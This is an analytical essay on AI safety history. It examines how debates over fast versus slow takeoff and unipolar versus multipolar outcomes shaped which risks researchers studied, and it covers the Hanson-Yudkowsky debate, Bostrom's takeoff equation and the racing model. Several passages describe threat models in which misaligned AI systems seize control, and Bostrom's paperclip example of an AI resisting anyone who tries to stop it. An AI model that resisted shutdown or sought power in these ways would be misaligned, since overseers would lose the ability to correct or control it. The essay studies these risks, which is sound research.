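# How framing axes in AI safety shaped which risks were studied

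## Framing axes and the early field of AI safety

AI safety is the field of research that tries to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Much of it began with a few writers and philosophers who, around 2000, worried less about existing computers than about future systems more capable than people. Their greatest fear was existential risk, which *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defined as a risk whose bad outcome would either wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or drastically and permanently reduce its prospects. A world government that permanently froze human development would therefore count, even if humanity survived.

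Much of the field's technical work is called alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Definitions differ on whose wishes count. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023), a history of the field, defines a system as aligned if it behaves according to the values of some particular entity, which may be a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. A system that faithfully served a dictator would count as aligned under this definition, so success at alignment would not by itself end existential risk.

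Over two decades, people in AI safety came to sort their disagreements along five contrasts. They debated whether takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it, would be fast or slow; whether one actor would dominate the world or several would share power; whether advanced AI would be a tool that reports answers or an agent that pursues a goal; whether harm would come from accidents or misuse; and whether anyone should work on a future catastrophe while AI was already harming people. These questions are reasonable, but some risks didn't fit well on any of the five contrasts, including a slow loss of human influence that nobody planned, and researchers were late to name them. It is less clear whether the contrasts contributed to the delay, a question for which the social sciences have some useful vocabulary.

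### Framing, and what an axis is

In *Framing*, the communication scholar Entman (1993) defines framing as selecting some aspects of a matter and making them more noticeable, meaningful or memorable in a text, in a way that promotes a particular view of what the problem is, what causes it, how to judge it or what to do about it.

Entman's best-known illustration is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. 72 per cent chose the certain option. When Kahneman and Tversky instead said that 400 people would die under that option, only 22 per cent chose it.

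Drawing attention to one aspect of an issue draws it away from others, and Entman thought the omissions could matter as much as the emphasis. His example is the American debate before the 1991 Gulf War. Political elites argued over whether to attack Iraq soon or to give sanctions more time and probably go to war later. This was in one sense a real contest, and the press reported facts and opinions on both sides, but the elites tacitly agreed not to argue for negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. Because no prominent person argued for negotiation, journalists did not regard it as news. Without coverage it won few supporters, so politicians felt no pressure to take it up.

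The choice between war soon and war later is an example of a framing axis, a contrast that a field (here, a political class) uses to sort its scenarios and disagreements. People at opposite ends disagree sincerely, but they agree on what the disagreement is about.

Kwak, An and colleagues (2020), in *FrameAxis*, turned a similar idea into a measurement. Their method represents words as vectors and treats an axis as the difference between the vectors of two opposites, such as "legal" and "illegal". Each word in a text gets a score c(w), the cosine similarity between its own vector and the axis. If n(w) is the number of times the word occurs, and B is the average score across the whole body of texts under study, then

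bias = Σ n(w) c(w) / Σ n(w)

intensity = Σ n(w) (c(w) − B)² / Σ n(w)

Bias measures which end of an axis a text leans towards, and intensity measures how heavily the text uses that axis. An article on immigration that gives equal room to "legal" and "illegal" has little bias and high intensity, and it may still not mention segregation. Kwak and colleagues do not offer the method as a replacement for close reading. The distinction is still useful, because a research literature with as many papers on slow takeoff as on fast takeoff would be balanced but would still focus on the speed of takeoff.

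### How an axis can steer research

Framing axes most directly affect which scenarios people write up. Once researchers agree that speed matters, they naturally go on to describe a fast disaster and a slow one. Burden and colleagues summarise four prominent accounts of how alignment might fail, which fill a two-by-two grid. Progress is rapid in two of them and gradual in the other two. In each pair, one story has AI systems pursuing a badly chosen training objective (outer misalignment), and the other has them acquiring a different objective during training (inner misalignment). All four end with misaligned AI systems in control. Their chapter also mentions other sources of existential risk, including misuse, nuclear instability and a decline in people's ability to deliberate, but lists them in a single sentence. That balance is to be expected in a chapter mostly about alignment, so the example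 illustrates the effect but is only weak evidence for it. Another, simpler reason why some scenarios get written up and others do not is the "good-story bias" Bostrom warned of in 2002, a tendency to find dramatic futures more plausible than dull ones because fiction has made them familiar.

An axis also affects which projects look worth doing. Cottier and Shah, in *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (2019), diagrammed the beliefs that lead researchers to favour different approaches. Someone who expects the first human-level AI to be a single goal-directed agent has reason to want something close to a proof that it is safe, since one mistake could be final, while someone who expects no sudden jump in capability can plan to run experiments, notice failures and fix them. The diagram included "creeping failure", in which small problems pile up as people come to rely on AI, but Cottier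 and Shah had chosen ideas "closely connected to the problem of artificial systems optimizing adversarially against humans". A commenter replied that this left out misuse and structural risk, meaning harm from the incentives and conditions around AI that no single actor could prevent by behaving better. The commenter thought the narrow scope was sensible and only wished that Cottier and Shah had made it more explicit.

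A framing axis can also leave unexamined the assumptions that both ends share. People arguing about when to go to war, for example, have no occasion to defend the assumption that war is coming. This effect is the hardest to document because the evidence for it is a lack of research on a risk, which can have many causes. Researchers may have judged the risk unlikely, seen no way to make progress on it, or found nobody to fund the work. Entman cautioned that finding a frame in a text does not show that it influenced readers. Specialists who have thought about a subject for ten years may also respond to framing differently from volunteers answering a question about an imaginary disease.

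Four questions help to keep these effects apart:

1. What did the axis vary?
2. What research did it justify?
3. What did both ends share?
4. What had no place on it?

The framing axis in the Iraq debate was when to use force. It justified reporting and argument both for and against waiting. People at both ends defined the problem the same way and expected that war would probably settle it, and negotiation had no place on the axis.

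### From Good to *Superintelligence*

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described the idea behind most early writing on AI risk. He imagined a machine that could outdo any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, in what Good called an "intelligence explosion". He argued that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. In 1993 the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularised the term "singularity" for the same prospect and raised the possibility of human extinction. The futurist Ray Kurzweil was much more optimistic, and the astronomer Martin Rees placed both men at the edge of the visionary fringe or beyond. Burden and colleagues, who divide this history into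 three eras, regard Rees's scepticism as reasonable because nobody yet had a formal theory or much evidence.

In their account the second era begins in 2000, when Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. (EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins as co-founders.) The institute at first meant to build a safe advanced AI itself. Yudkowsky's default scenario was a self-modifying system that would improve so quickly that it potentially had almost absolute physical power over the world. The main question was then whether its designers had made it "Friendly", or benevolent towards people. The institute later turned to studying the dangers of such a system. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, give its aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe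 resulting from an intelligence explosion, an aim that presupposes a view of how advanced AI will arrive.

From 2006 to 2012 the institute ran an annual public conference, the Singularity Summit. It then sold the conference to Singularity University and, to avoid confusion between the two organisations, renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI (2013) announced the new name on 30 January of that year. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records that the institute also shifted away from public outreach and towards mathematics at this point.

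The philosopher Nick Bostrom came to AI from a wider interest in catastrophe. Bostrom's 2002 paper sorted existential risks into four classes:

- bangs, or sudden extinction by accident or design;
- crunches, in which humanity survives but never develops further;
- shrieks, in which a technologically transformed civilisation realises only a narrow band of what was possible;
- whimpers, in which such a civilisation drifts, gradually but irrevocably, away from everything people value.

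Bostrom counts a badly programmed superintelligence (an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field) among the bangs. The shrieks include a small group controlling the first superintelligence and imposing its own values on everyone. He also thought that the slow erosion of human values by evolutionary competition should weigh heavily in long-term strategy. One of the field's founding papers therefore already covered concentrated power and gradual loss, although the losses it calls whimpers begin only after humanity has turned into something else. This counts against the simple story that early researchers lacked these concepts.

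Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005. According to Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, a history by one of its researchers, the early institute had three salaried research staff besides its director and worked largely on the ethics of human enhancement. Its focus shifted toward AI after Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009 and the chapter on AI grew into *Superintelligence*, published in 2014. During that time, FHI hired its first technical AI safety researchers.

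Burden and colleagues compress what was by then the standard argument into three steps. First, progress in AI will be discontinuous and will produce a generally capable, goal-directed superintelligence able to dominate the rest of the world. Second, almost any goal it had would lead to an existential catastrophe. Third, building it will therefore lead to such a catastrophe unless its designers are very careful. Two ideas support the second step. The orthogonality thesis holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, so a very intelligent system need not have decent aims. Instrumental convergence is the tendency of systems with different goals to seek the same means, such as resources and their own survival. In Bostrom's example, a system whose goal is to make paperclips turns the Earth into a paperclip factory and resists anyone who tries to stop it.

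### Money, laboratories and governance

The field had little money before *Superintelligence*. Sandberg reports that 60 per cent of FHI's funding up to 2016 came from Oxford's Martin School, which the technology author James Martin had endowed, and the rest from a reinsurance company and private donors. Larger sums followed the book. FHI researchers received $1.8 million in 2015 from the first grant round of the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks from powerful technologies. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with close ties to effective altruism (a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good), gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. It had also given MIRI more than $14.7 million by July 2022, according to EA Forum. The field's two oldest institutes thus came to depend heavily on one funder. Sandberg describes the money as unrestricted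 and says it freed FHI from chasing academic grants for less relevant work, so this dependence does not show that the funder chose the institutes' topics.

Deep learning, the training of large many-layered neural networks, began its rapid rise in 2012 and gave safety researchers real systems to study. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 agenda by researchers at Google, OpenAI and two universities, restated the older worries in machine-learning terms. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) lists the agenda's five problems: harmful side effects, systems that game their reward, supervision of tasks too large for people to check, safe exploration, and reliability in conditions that differ from training. Companies set up their own safety teams. According to *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021), the field still had no conference of its own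 by 2021, but the main machine-learning conferences regularly held workshops on AI safety.

The pursuit of respectability may have made technical papers on AI safety less open about existential risk. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) wrote that they knew of no technical research agenda that explicitly discussed existential risk from AI at length. One reason they gave was that computer scientists were not in the habit of assessing the potential harms of their inventions in print. Someone who read only the technical papers would have had trouble learning what worried many of the researchers who wrote them.

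Academic work on governance came later still. Sandberg recalls a growing sense at FHI that a technical solution might not be enough, because someone would have to make sure developers used it. The political scientist Allan Dafoe joined in 2017 to set up a Governance of AI Program, which became FHI's largest team. It left Oxford in 2021 and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. FHI closed in April 2024, after years of friction with the Oxford faculty that housed it. It had published an influential report on malicious uses of AI in 2018, but Sandberg writes that FHI's focus was mainly on risk from AI systems "with no human maliciousness".

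This history covers one community, and other people define the field differently. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of peer-reviewed research, found work on a wide range of risks across the whole life of an AI system, most of it far from the concerns of Good and Vinge. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) finds that some researchers and organisations in practice restrict the field, wholly or mainly, to catastrophic risk from future systems. The contrasts between fast and slow takeoff and between tool and agent belong to this narrower field, so claims about what they left out apply only to it.

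In the third era that Burden and colleagues describe, critics scrutinized the standard argument, usually one premise at a time. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano disputed the premise of a sudden jump, arguing that slightly worse versions of a technology usually come first. Eric Drexler, at FHI, disputed the premise of a single general agent and proposed a large collection of limited AI services instead. A dispute over one premise creates an axis with the standard argument at one end, and someone who takes the other end can still accept the remaining premises. Christiano's gradual scenarios have no jump and no lone superintelligence, but AI systems with the wrong goals still end up with most of the power.

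## Fast or slow takeoff

The idea of a sudden jump, which Christiano disputed, goes back to Good's intelligence explosion. Good's argument doesn't depend on how long the explosion takes, and duration became a separate question only when people tried to plan for it. If AI goes from human level to far beyond it in a few days, nobody will have time to test a system, repair it or pass a law about it, so the first system has to be safe from the start. If the change takes several decades, people could do all of those things.

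### The debate of 2008

In late 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about takeoff speed in a long series of posts on the blog Overcoming Bias. MIRI later published the posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is slang for an AI that improves itself very quickly.

Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool, which plans to build tools that help it build better tools, keep the best ones to itself, and emerge only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people improve computers. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, years ahead of everyone else, but it then lost most of its funding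 and dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that a few key insights are never enough, because tools also need thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He saw no reason why a small team of AI minds would be an exception.

Yudkowsky's answer was recursion, meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further improvement. Engelbart's tools made his team somewhat more productive but no smarter, whereas an AI that improves its own design becomes a better designer. Yudkowsky thought recursion, together with advantages that build on earlier ones, explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not.

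Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on more than the length of their debate suggests. In one post, Hanson listed factors that decide how far the best competitor pulls ahead of the rest, such as how easily information leaks and how much depends on a few crucial design choices. Yudkowsky accepted the list, added to it, and complained that Hanson should have called the post "Local vs. Global Takeoff". Hanson mainly doubted that one small group could outrun everyone else, which is a separate question from how fast AI as a whole improves. Many people continued to conflate the two questions and assumed that a fast takeoff would leave a single winner.

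### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gave the axis its standard form in 2014. Bostrom distinguished three durations. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. He then expressed the speed as a ratio:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort going into making the system smarter. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. When recalcitrance is high, a lot of work produces a small gain.

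In an invented example, human-level intelligence is 1, a team of human researchers supplies one unit of effort a year, and recalcitrance starts at 4. By the equation, intelligence rises by a quarter of a unit a year. If the AI takes over the research, effort equals the AI's own intelligence, I, and the outcome depends on how recalcitrance then changes.

| Who does the research | Recalcitrance | Yearly improvement | Time to reach 10 | Time to reach 100 |
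|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | stays at 4 | 1/4 | 36 years | 396 years |
| The AI | stays at 4 | I/4 | 9.2 years | 18.4 years |
| The AI | falls as 4/I | I²/4 | 3.6 years | 3.96 years |
| The AI | rises as 4I | 1/4 | 36 years | 396 years |

If each improvement makes the next one easier, the step from 10 to 100 takes about four months. If each makes the next one harder in the same proportion, an AI working on itself gets no further than the human team did. Self-improvement alone therefore doesn't guarantee an explosion. The outcome depends on whether research gets harder faster than the researchers get better. Hanson's argument that AI advances through thousands of small insights is a reason to expect high recalcitrance. Yudkowsky's argument about recursion concerns optimization power, and it leads to a rapid explosion only if recalcitrance doesn't rise to match.

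The start and end of a takeoff are less clearly defined than the equation. AI systems have surpassed people at some tasks long before others, so a takeoff may have no clear start, and its end, "superintelligence", is no easier to define.

### Christiano's four-year doubling

Christiano's 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds" changed what people meant by a "slow" takeoff. By then Hanson's position was out of date, partly because he had expected AI to begin as uploaded human brains, but machine learning had advanced much faster than brain uploading. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano took over the gradualist side of the debate, though he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

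Christiano proposed defining takeoff speed by the growth of world output. Takeoff is slow, on his definition, if output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the start of the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years takes constant growth of about 19 per cent a year (2^(1/4) − 1), and doubling in one year takes growth of 100 per cent. World output now grows by roughly 3 per cent a year, a rate at which it doubles in about 23 years.

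A takeoff that Christiano called "slow" can involve growth at six times today's rate, followed immediately by growth at more than thirty times today's rate. World output would quadruple in five years, which would take 47 years at 3 per cent growth. Bostrom's slow takeoff lasts decades or longer. The comparison is rough, because Bostrom timed the growth of intelligence after human level and Christiano timed the growth of output on the way up, but much of what Christiano called slow would be moderate in Bostrom's terms.

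Christiano expected weaker systems to transform the world before the strongest arrive, because developers try at every stage to make AI as useful as they can. Believers in a fast takeoff often replied that humans have achieved far more than chimpanzees with only modestly different brains. Christiano answered that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for technology, so the gap reflects a change in what evolution selected for and is weak evidence about developers who have aimed at usefulness all along. That answer works less well against a comparison between humans. Von Neumann's brain was about the same size as anyone else's, yet he was far better than most people at inventing things. Christiano's critics also suggested that the last missing piece might be an algorithm so much more efficient than earlier ones that ability would jump as soon as someone found it. When Yudkowsky and Christiano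 debated the essay directly in 2021, neither changed the other's mind.

Economic growth is also an imperfect measure of AI progress. As *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out, AI could improve gradually but barely affect total output until it was nearly transformative. Suppose AI makes up 1 per cent of the economy and quadruples every year, while everything else grows by 3 per cent. Total output rises by 6 per cent in the first year, 14 in the second, 42 in the third and 113 in the fourth. Output grew by only 79 per cent in the four years before that fourth year, short of a doubling, so the takeoff is fast by Christiano's definition even though the AI sector grew at a steady rate.

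### What each end justified

Cottier and Shah linked the expected speed of takeoff to the choice between proof and experiment. MIRI's technical agenda in the mid-2010s is the clearest example of work suited to a fast takeoff. Its researchers studied four questions that did not require a working system: how an agent can trust a successor smarter than itself, what it should believe about mathematical statements it has not yet proved, how it should make decisions when other agents can predict it, and why it would allow people to switch it off.

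Christiano called his alternative "prosaic" alignment. It assumed that people would build advanced AI with techniques much like existing ones, so researchers could start with the machine learning of the time. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. In other proposals, weaker AI systems helped a person supervise a stronger one, or two systems argued opposite sides before a human judge. Companies would probably try simple versions of these methods anyway, since they also want to check the work of systems too capable for people to check unaided. On that view, a worried researcher could help most by finding out where the methods would fail.

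The expected speed of takeoff changed who researchers thought would work on alignment. In a fast takeoff, the danger never looks much more obvious than it does today, so most of the relevant work must come from people who already fear extinction. In a slow takeoff, many alignment problems appear first in ordinary products, and a large industry works on them. Researchers then have to guess, partly on sociological grounds, which problems that industry will overlook.

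Someone who expected a fast takeoff with one winner also had a short and fairly clear list of priorities: persuade the leading laboratories to care about safety, solve alignment as rigorously as possible because there would be only one attempt, and perhaps talk to governments in case they took over the laboratories. The priorities were vaguer for a slow takeoff with many competitors. Companies would have ever stronger commercial reasons to neglect safety, private interests might capture governments, and AI-made propaganda might impair governments' ability to function, but it was much less obvious what anyone should do about these problems. Some people changed their minds about takeoff speed around 2021, which left them with priorities suited to a scenario they no longer expected.

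The contrast between the two programmes is easy to exaggerate. MIRI had other reasons to prefer theory, including that nothing remotely like the system it feared existed yet. Several researchers also argued that alignment work was urgent at either speed. A ten-year takeoff would be too short if the research took eleven years, and persuading every developer to adopt a finished solution might take years more. They also thought that a low "alignment tax", the extra cost of making a system safe, was needed in both cases. Companies may well accept 1 per cent more training time, but they are much less likely to accept a hundred times the computing power and a three-year delay.

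Cotton-Barratt and Ord gave the most explicit argument about where to direct safety research, and it explains much of the field's early emphasis on fast takeoff. They thought a slow takeoff was clearly better because researchers would know what kind of system they faced, the public would become alarmed, and the amount of safety work might grow to hundreds of times what people had done before. They therefore recommended that research at the time focus on the fast case, where little other work would ever be done. They believed the safety community had already taken this into account.

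Suppose each doubling of safety work brings the same benefit, and a slow takeoff attracts a hundred times as much work as a fast one. An extra hour of work today is then worth a hundred times as much if takeoff is fast. Someone who gives a fast takeoff only a 10 per cent chance should still prioritise it, because work on it has about eleven times the expected value. A field that followed this reasoning would publish mostly on fast takeoff even if nearly all its members expected a slow one, so paper counts are poor evidence of what people in the field believed.

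Cotton-Barratt and Ord added that people choosing a strategy, rather than a research project, should not simply assume a fast takeoff, because their choices might affect the speed. They suggested that designs imitating the brain might be preferable because their opacity, which safety researchers disliked, would make self-improvement harder.

### Forecasts since 2023

In 2023 the researcher Tom Davidson published a model that tied takeoff to computing power. In the model, AI improves without sudden leaps as developers spend more on training and find better algorithms. Astral Codex Ten reported his estimate that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and less than another year to become significantly superhuman. The review compared this to skiing down Mount Everest, where every metre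 follows smoothly from the last. A continuous takeoff can still be too fast for any of the institutions that are supposed to respond to it. Continuity became a common working assumption, and Google DeepMind adopted a version of it in its approach to safety.

In 2025, researchers at Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, returned to the question of recalcitrance by asking whether progress would speed up or slow down if AI improved only its own software, on a fixed stock of chips. It speeds up if each doubling of cumulative research effort yields more than one doubling of software efficiency (the third row of the table above). Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, uses this loop to distinguish the fast and slow views. On the fast view, software alone produces vastly superhuman AI within months of AI research being fully automated. On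 the slow view, the loop must also include chip factories, robots and the rest of the physical supply chain, and the world becomes unrecognisable within years. Cotra suspects that most people who dismiss existential risk now expect no takeoff at all, even when they expect human-level AI soon.

The forecasts have swung sharply. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Eleven months later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reversed direction. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and had guessed that AI was responsible for roughly 80 per cent of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues estimated from these figures that AI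 was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model-based forecast had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November.

All of them now think that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They see a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Several rough methods gave dates between early 2027 and mid-2028. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because most of them draw on the same few months of acceleration, and METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 for Anthropic's overall speed-up.

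Christiano, the most prominent gradualist, has shifted too. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview published in November, he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. World output has not yet doubled within four years, so if superintelligence arrived that soon and the economy then took off, the takeoff would be fast by his own definition. His 2018 view already gave a fast takeoff a one-third probability, so this forecast doesn't quite overturn it.

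Others remain doubtful. The futurist Ramez Naam makes the sceptical case on self-improvement in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (Naam, 2026). In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20 per cent chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil's opponent in that discussion, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the November update, puts the chance above 50 per cent.

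### How fast people lose influence

All of these definitions measure how fast capability, output or technology grows, not how fast people lose their say over companies, governments and culture. If AI stopped improving tomorrow, there would be no takeoff, but businesses and ministries could still spend thirty years handing decisions over to it, and by the end people might be unable to take those decisions back. Conversely, people might remain formally in charge of obedient systems for a generation after a fast takeoff, while gradually forgetting how to manage without them.

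The axis from fast to slow takeoff had no separate place for a slow loss of influence. It fit most obviously at the slow end, which most people regarded as safer. Cotton-Barratt and Ord's reasons for preferring a slow takeoff assume that people will notice the danger and still be able to act on it. They expected public concern to match or exceed concern about climate change, and the existing balance of power to survive for a while. If people are losing the ability to act together, the extra years may help much less. The calculation that favoured research on fast takeoff has the same weakness, because it relies on a large future workforce to handle the slow case.

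Before reading Christiano's essay, some readers had taken "slow takeoff" to mean that ordinary institutions would cope and there was little to worry about, which is some evidence that the label itself was reassuring. The label also entered arguments about policy. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reconstructs the position of Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, that a slow takeoff is safer and is more likely if advanced AI arrives early. On this view, time during takeoff is worth more than time before it, so it can make sense to give up some years before takeoff for more years during it. If a slow takeoff has dangers of its own, those extra years are worth less than this argument assumes.

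But many people did see danger in slow takeoff. Some pointed out that every year of widespread AI use without a disaster would make warnings sound more alarmist, and that a society dependent on AI would be unlikely to give it up. Others worried that companies would fix the faults customers noticed, leaving mostly the ones nobody could see. Slow takeoff also gives more competitors time to join the race, and a careful developer's AI would have to compete with systems whose makers had skipped the precautions. By the early 2020s there was an explicit argument against timing takeoff by economic growth, because people might pass the point of no return before growth sped up. Christiano himself described a gradual loss of control in his 2019 essay "What failure looks like".

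The axis therefore didn't prevent people from thinking of slow loss. At most it affected what they did about it, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord's reasoning could also explain that, since it was deliberate and public and would have favoured the fast case under any vocabulary. But the axis did let people mistake a judgement about one kind of speed for a judgement about another. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, avoids this by keeping separate timelines for the arrival of particular capabilities, their physical effects, the point after which human decisions no longer matter, and a visible takeover.

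People who expected rapid progress could still consider a wide range of risks. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect roughly a century of technological progress within a decade. Alongside AI takeover, they list concentrated power, the lock-in of particular values, new competitive pressures and damage to people's ability to work out what is true. They also ask which of these problems people can leave for a well-aligned superintelligence to solve, and which will arrive too early for that.

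Very short forecasts give people a reason to postpone work on slow harms. Lifland and colleagues argue that if AI systems that do research better than any human are coming in 2027, a pause or drastic slowdown is extremely urgent, because companies are not on track to align such systems and China could probably steal the means to build them. A loss of human influence over twenty years looks remote by comparison. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which would leave fourteen years in which companies and governments could come to depend on AI without an intelligence explosion.

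## One dominant power or many

The speed of takeoff mattered partly because people expected it to determine who would be in charge. A project that reached superintelligence years before anyone else might be able to run the world, while projects that reached it at about the same time would have to compete or make deals. Writers on AI safety called the first outcome unipolar and the second multipolar, and the contrast became a separate axis.

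### Singletons and decisive advantages

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, calls the extreme unipolar case a "singleton" and defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. This is much broader than world government in the usual sense. It includes a worldwide dictatorship or democratic republic, a superintelligent machine that nobody could challenge, and a moral code that everyone enforced on everyone else. A singleton could also contain many groups with different aims, as a liberal democracy does.

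Bostrom thought a good singleton could solve problems that independent states may never solve. It could end arms races, stop a small group from using a technological lead to harm everyone else, and prevent evolution from taking a terrible direction. The danger is a bad singleton. When a state ruins its economy today, its people can leave and its neighbours can overtake it or set a better example. A bad singleton would have no neighbours, and surveillance might make it permanent. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form. This could happen if a single agency gained a big lead in AI or nanotechnology and then stopped others from catching up.

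In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called a lead big enough for world domination a "decisive strategic advantage". People linked it to fast takeoff because the same lead in time produces a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. Suppose two projects are six months apart and their capability grows exponentially. If capability doubles every year, the leader is 1.4 times as capable as its rival. If it doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable, and if it doubles every week, 67 million times.

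Past races give some idea of how long leads last. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States did, and the United States launched a satellite less than four months after the Soviet Union. Bostrom concluded that in a takeoff of hours or days, the first project would almost certainly finish before the second began. In a takeoff of decades, several projects would probably go through it together. A lead doesn't guarantee domination, since the United States had the only atomic bombs for four years and did not conquer the world. Bostrom answered that a superintelligent AI might lack the doubts, aversion to large gambles and internal disagreements that restrain human governments.

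By the late 2010s many people found this picture unrealistic. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, paraphrased an objection he had often heard. Like Hanson, its supporters doubted that one project could outrun everyone else. They expected AI to spread through trade and theft, as the Industrial Revolution did, and they expected coalitions to form against any frontrunner. Kokotajlo used historical cases to argue that one project could still win a decisive advantage in a gradual takeoff. Both sides focused on whether anyone would get far enough ahead to dominate, without asking whether people could lose control with no one ahead.

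### What a multipolar world might be like

*Superintelligence* also has a chapter on multipolar outcomes, in which no single power dominates. It compares human workers to horses. Ploughs and carriages made horses more useful until tractors and cars replaced them, and the number in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about 2 million by the early 1950s. People, unlike horses, can own capital, so they might live very well on their investments after their wages disappeared. But software is easy to copy, and Bostrom expected digital workers to multiply until their wages barely covered the cost of running them. Competition might then favour minds that only worked and enjoyed none of it. In the bleakest version, the economy is technologically advanced but no conscious being is left to benefit.

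Hanson studied such a world in much more detail. *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy in which owners select and copy the most productive emulations of human brains, which then do most of the work. In an earlier model of space colonisation, Hanson found that without a singleton, competing colonists would use up the resources they were racing to claim. Bostrom cites this model as an argument for a singleton.

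From the start, these multipolar scenarios included harm that nobody intended and that didn't require anyone to seize power. But mostly economists and philosophers studied them, with little involvement from technical researchers. The scenarios also seemed remote because they required brain emulation or interstellar travel.

### One overseer, or a race

For anyone who expects a single AI to run the world, the urgent questions are whether it will do what its overseer wants and whether the overseer wants the right things. Researchers studying the first question typically assume one AI system and one source of instructions. The system might learn a person's preferences from their choices, explain its reasoning to them, or let them switch it off.

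People who considered scenarios with several AI developers mostly studied races. The best-known model is from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the precipice* (2013), in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

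A disaster is worth 0 to every team, and winning with an AI that works is worth 1. If a rival succeeds instead, a team gets 1 − e, where e is "enmity". At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and beating a rival is worth s × e. The team also takes on an extra risk ε of disaster, which matters only if it would have won anyway, with probability 1/n. It stops cutting corners when the gain equals the cost:

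se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

If μ is at least en, every team chooses complete safety. Otherwise the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en).

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The values in the table come from their formulas with μ = 2, which means the range of capability is twice the advantage a team can gain by dropping every precaution.

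| Teams | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each knows its own | Risk if all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity makes disaster more likely, and in these examples so do more teams. Surprisingly, so does knowledge of the teams' capabilities. A team that knows its rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners that it wouldn't have if it knew nothing about any team's capability. Extra teams can reduce the risk, however, if capability matters enough and each team knows only its own, because only weak teams then skip precautions, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. Armstrong and colleagues suggested merging teams, building trust between them, and favouring technologies in which skipping precautions brings little advantage.

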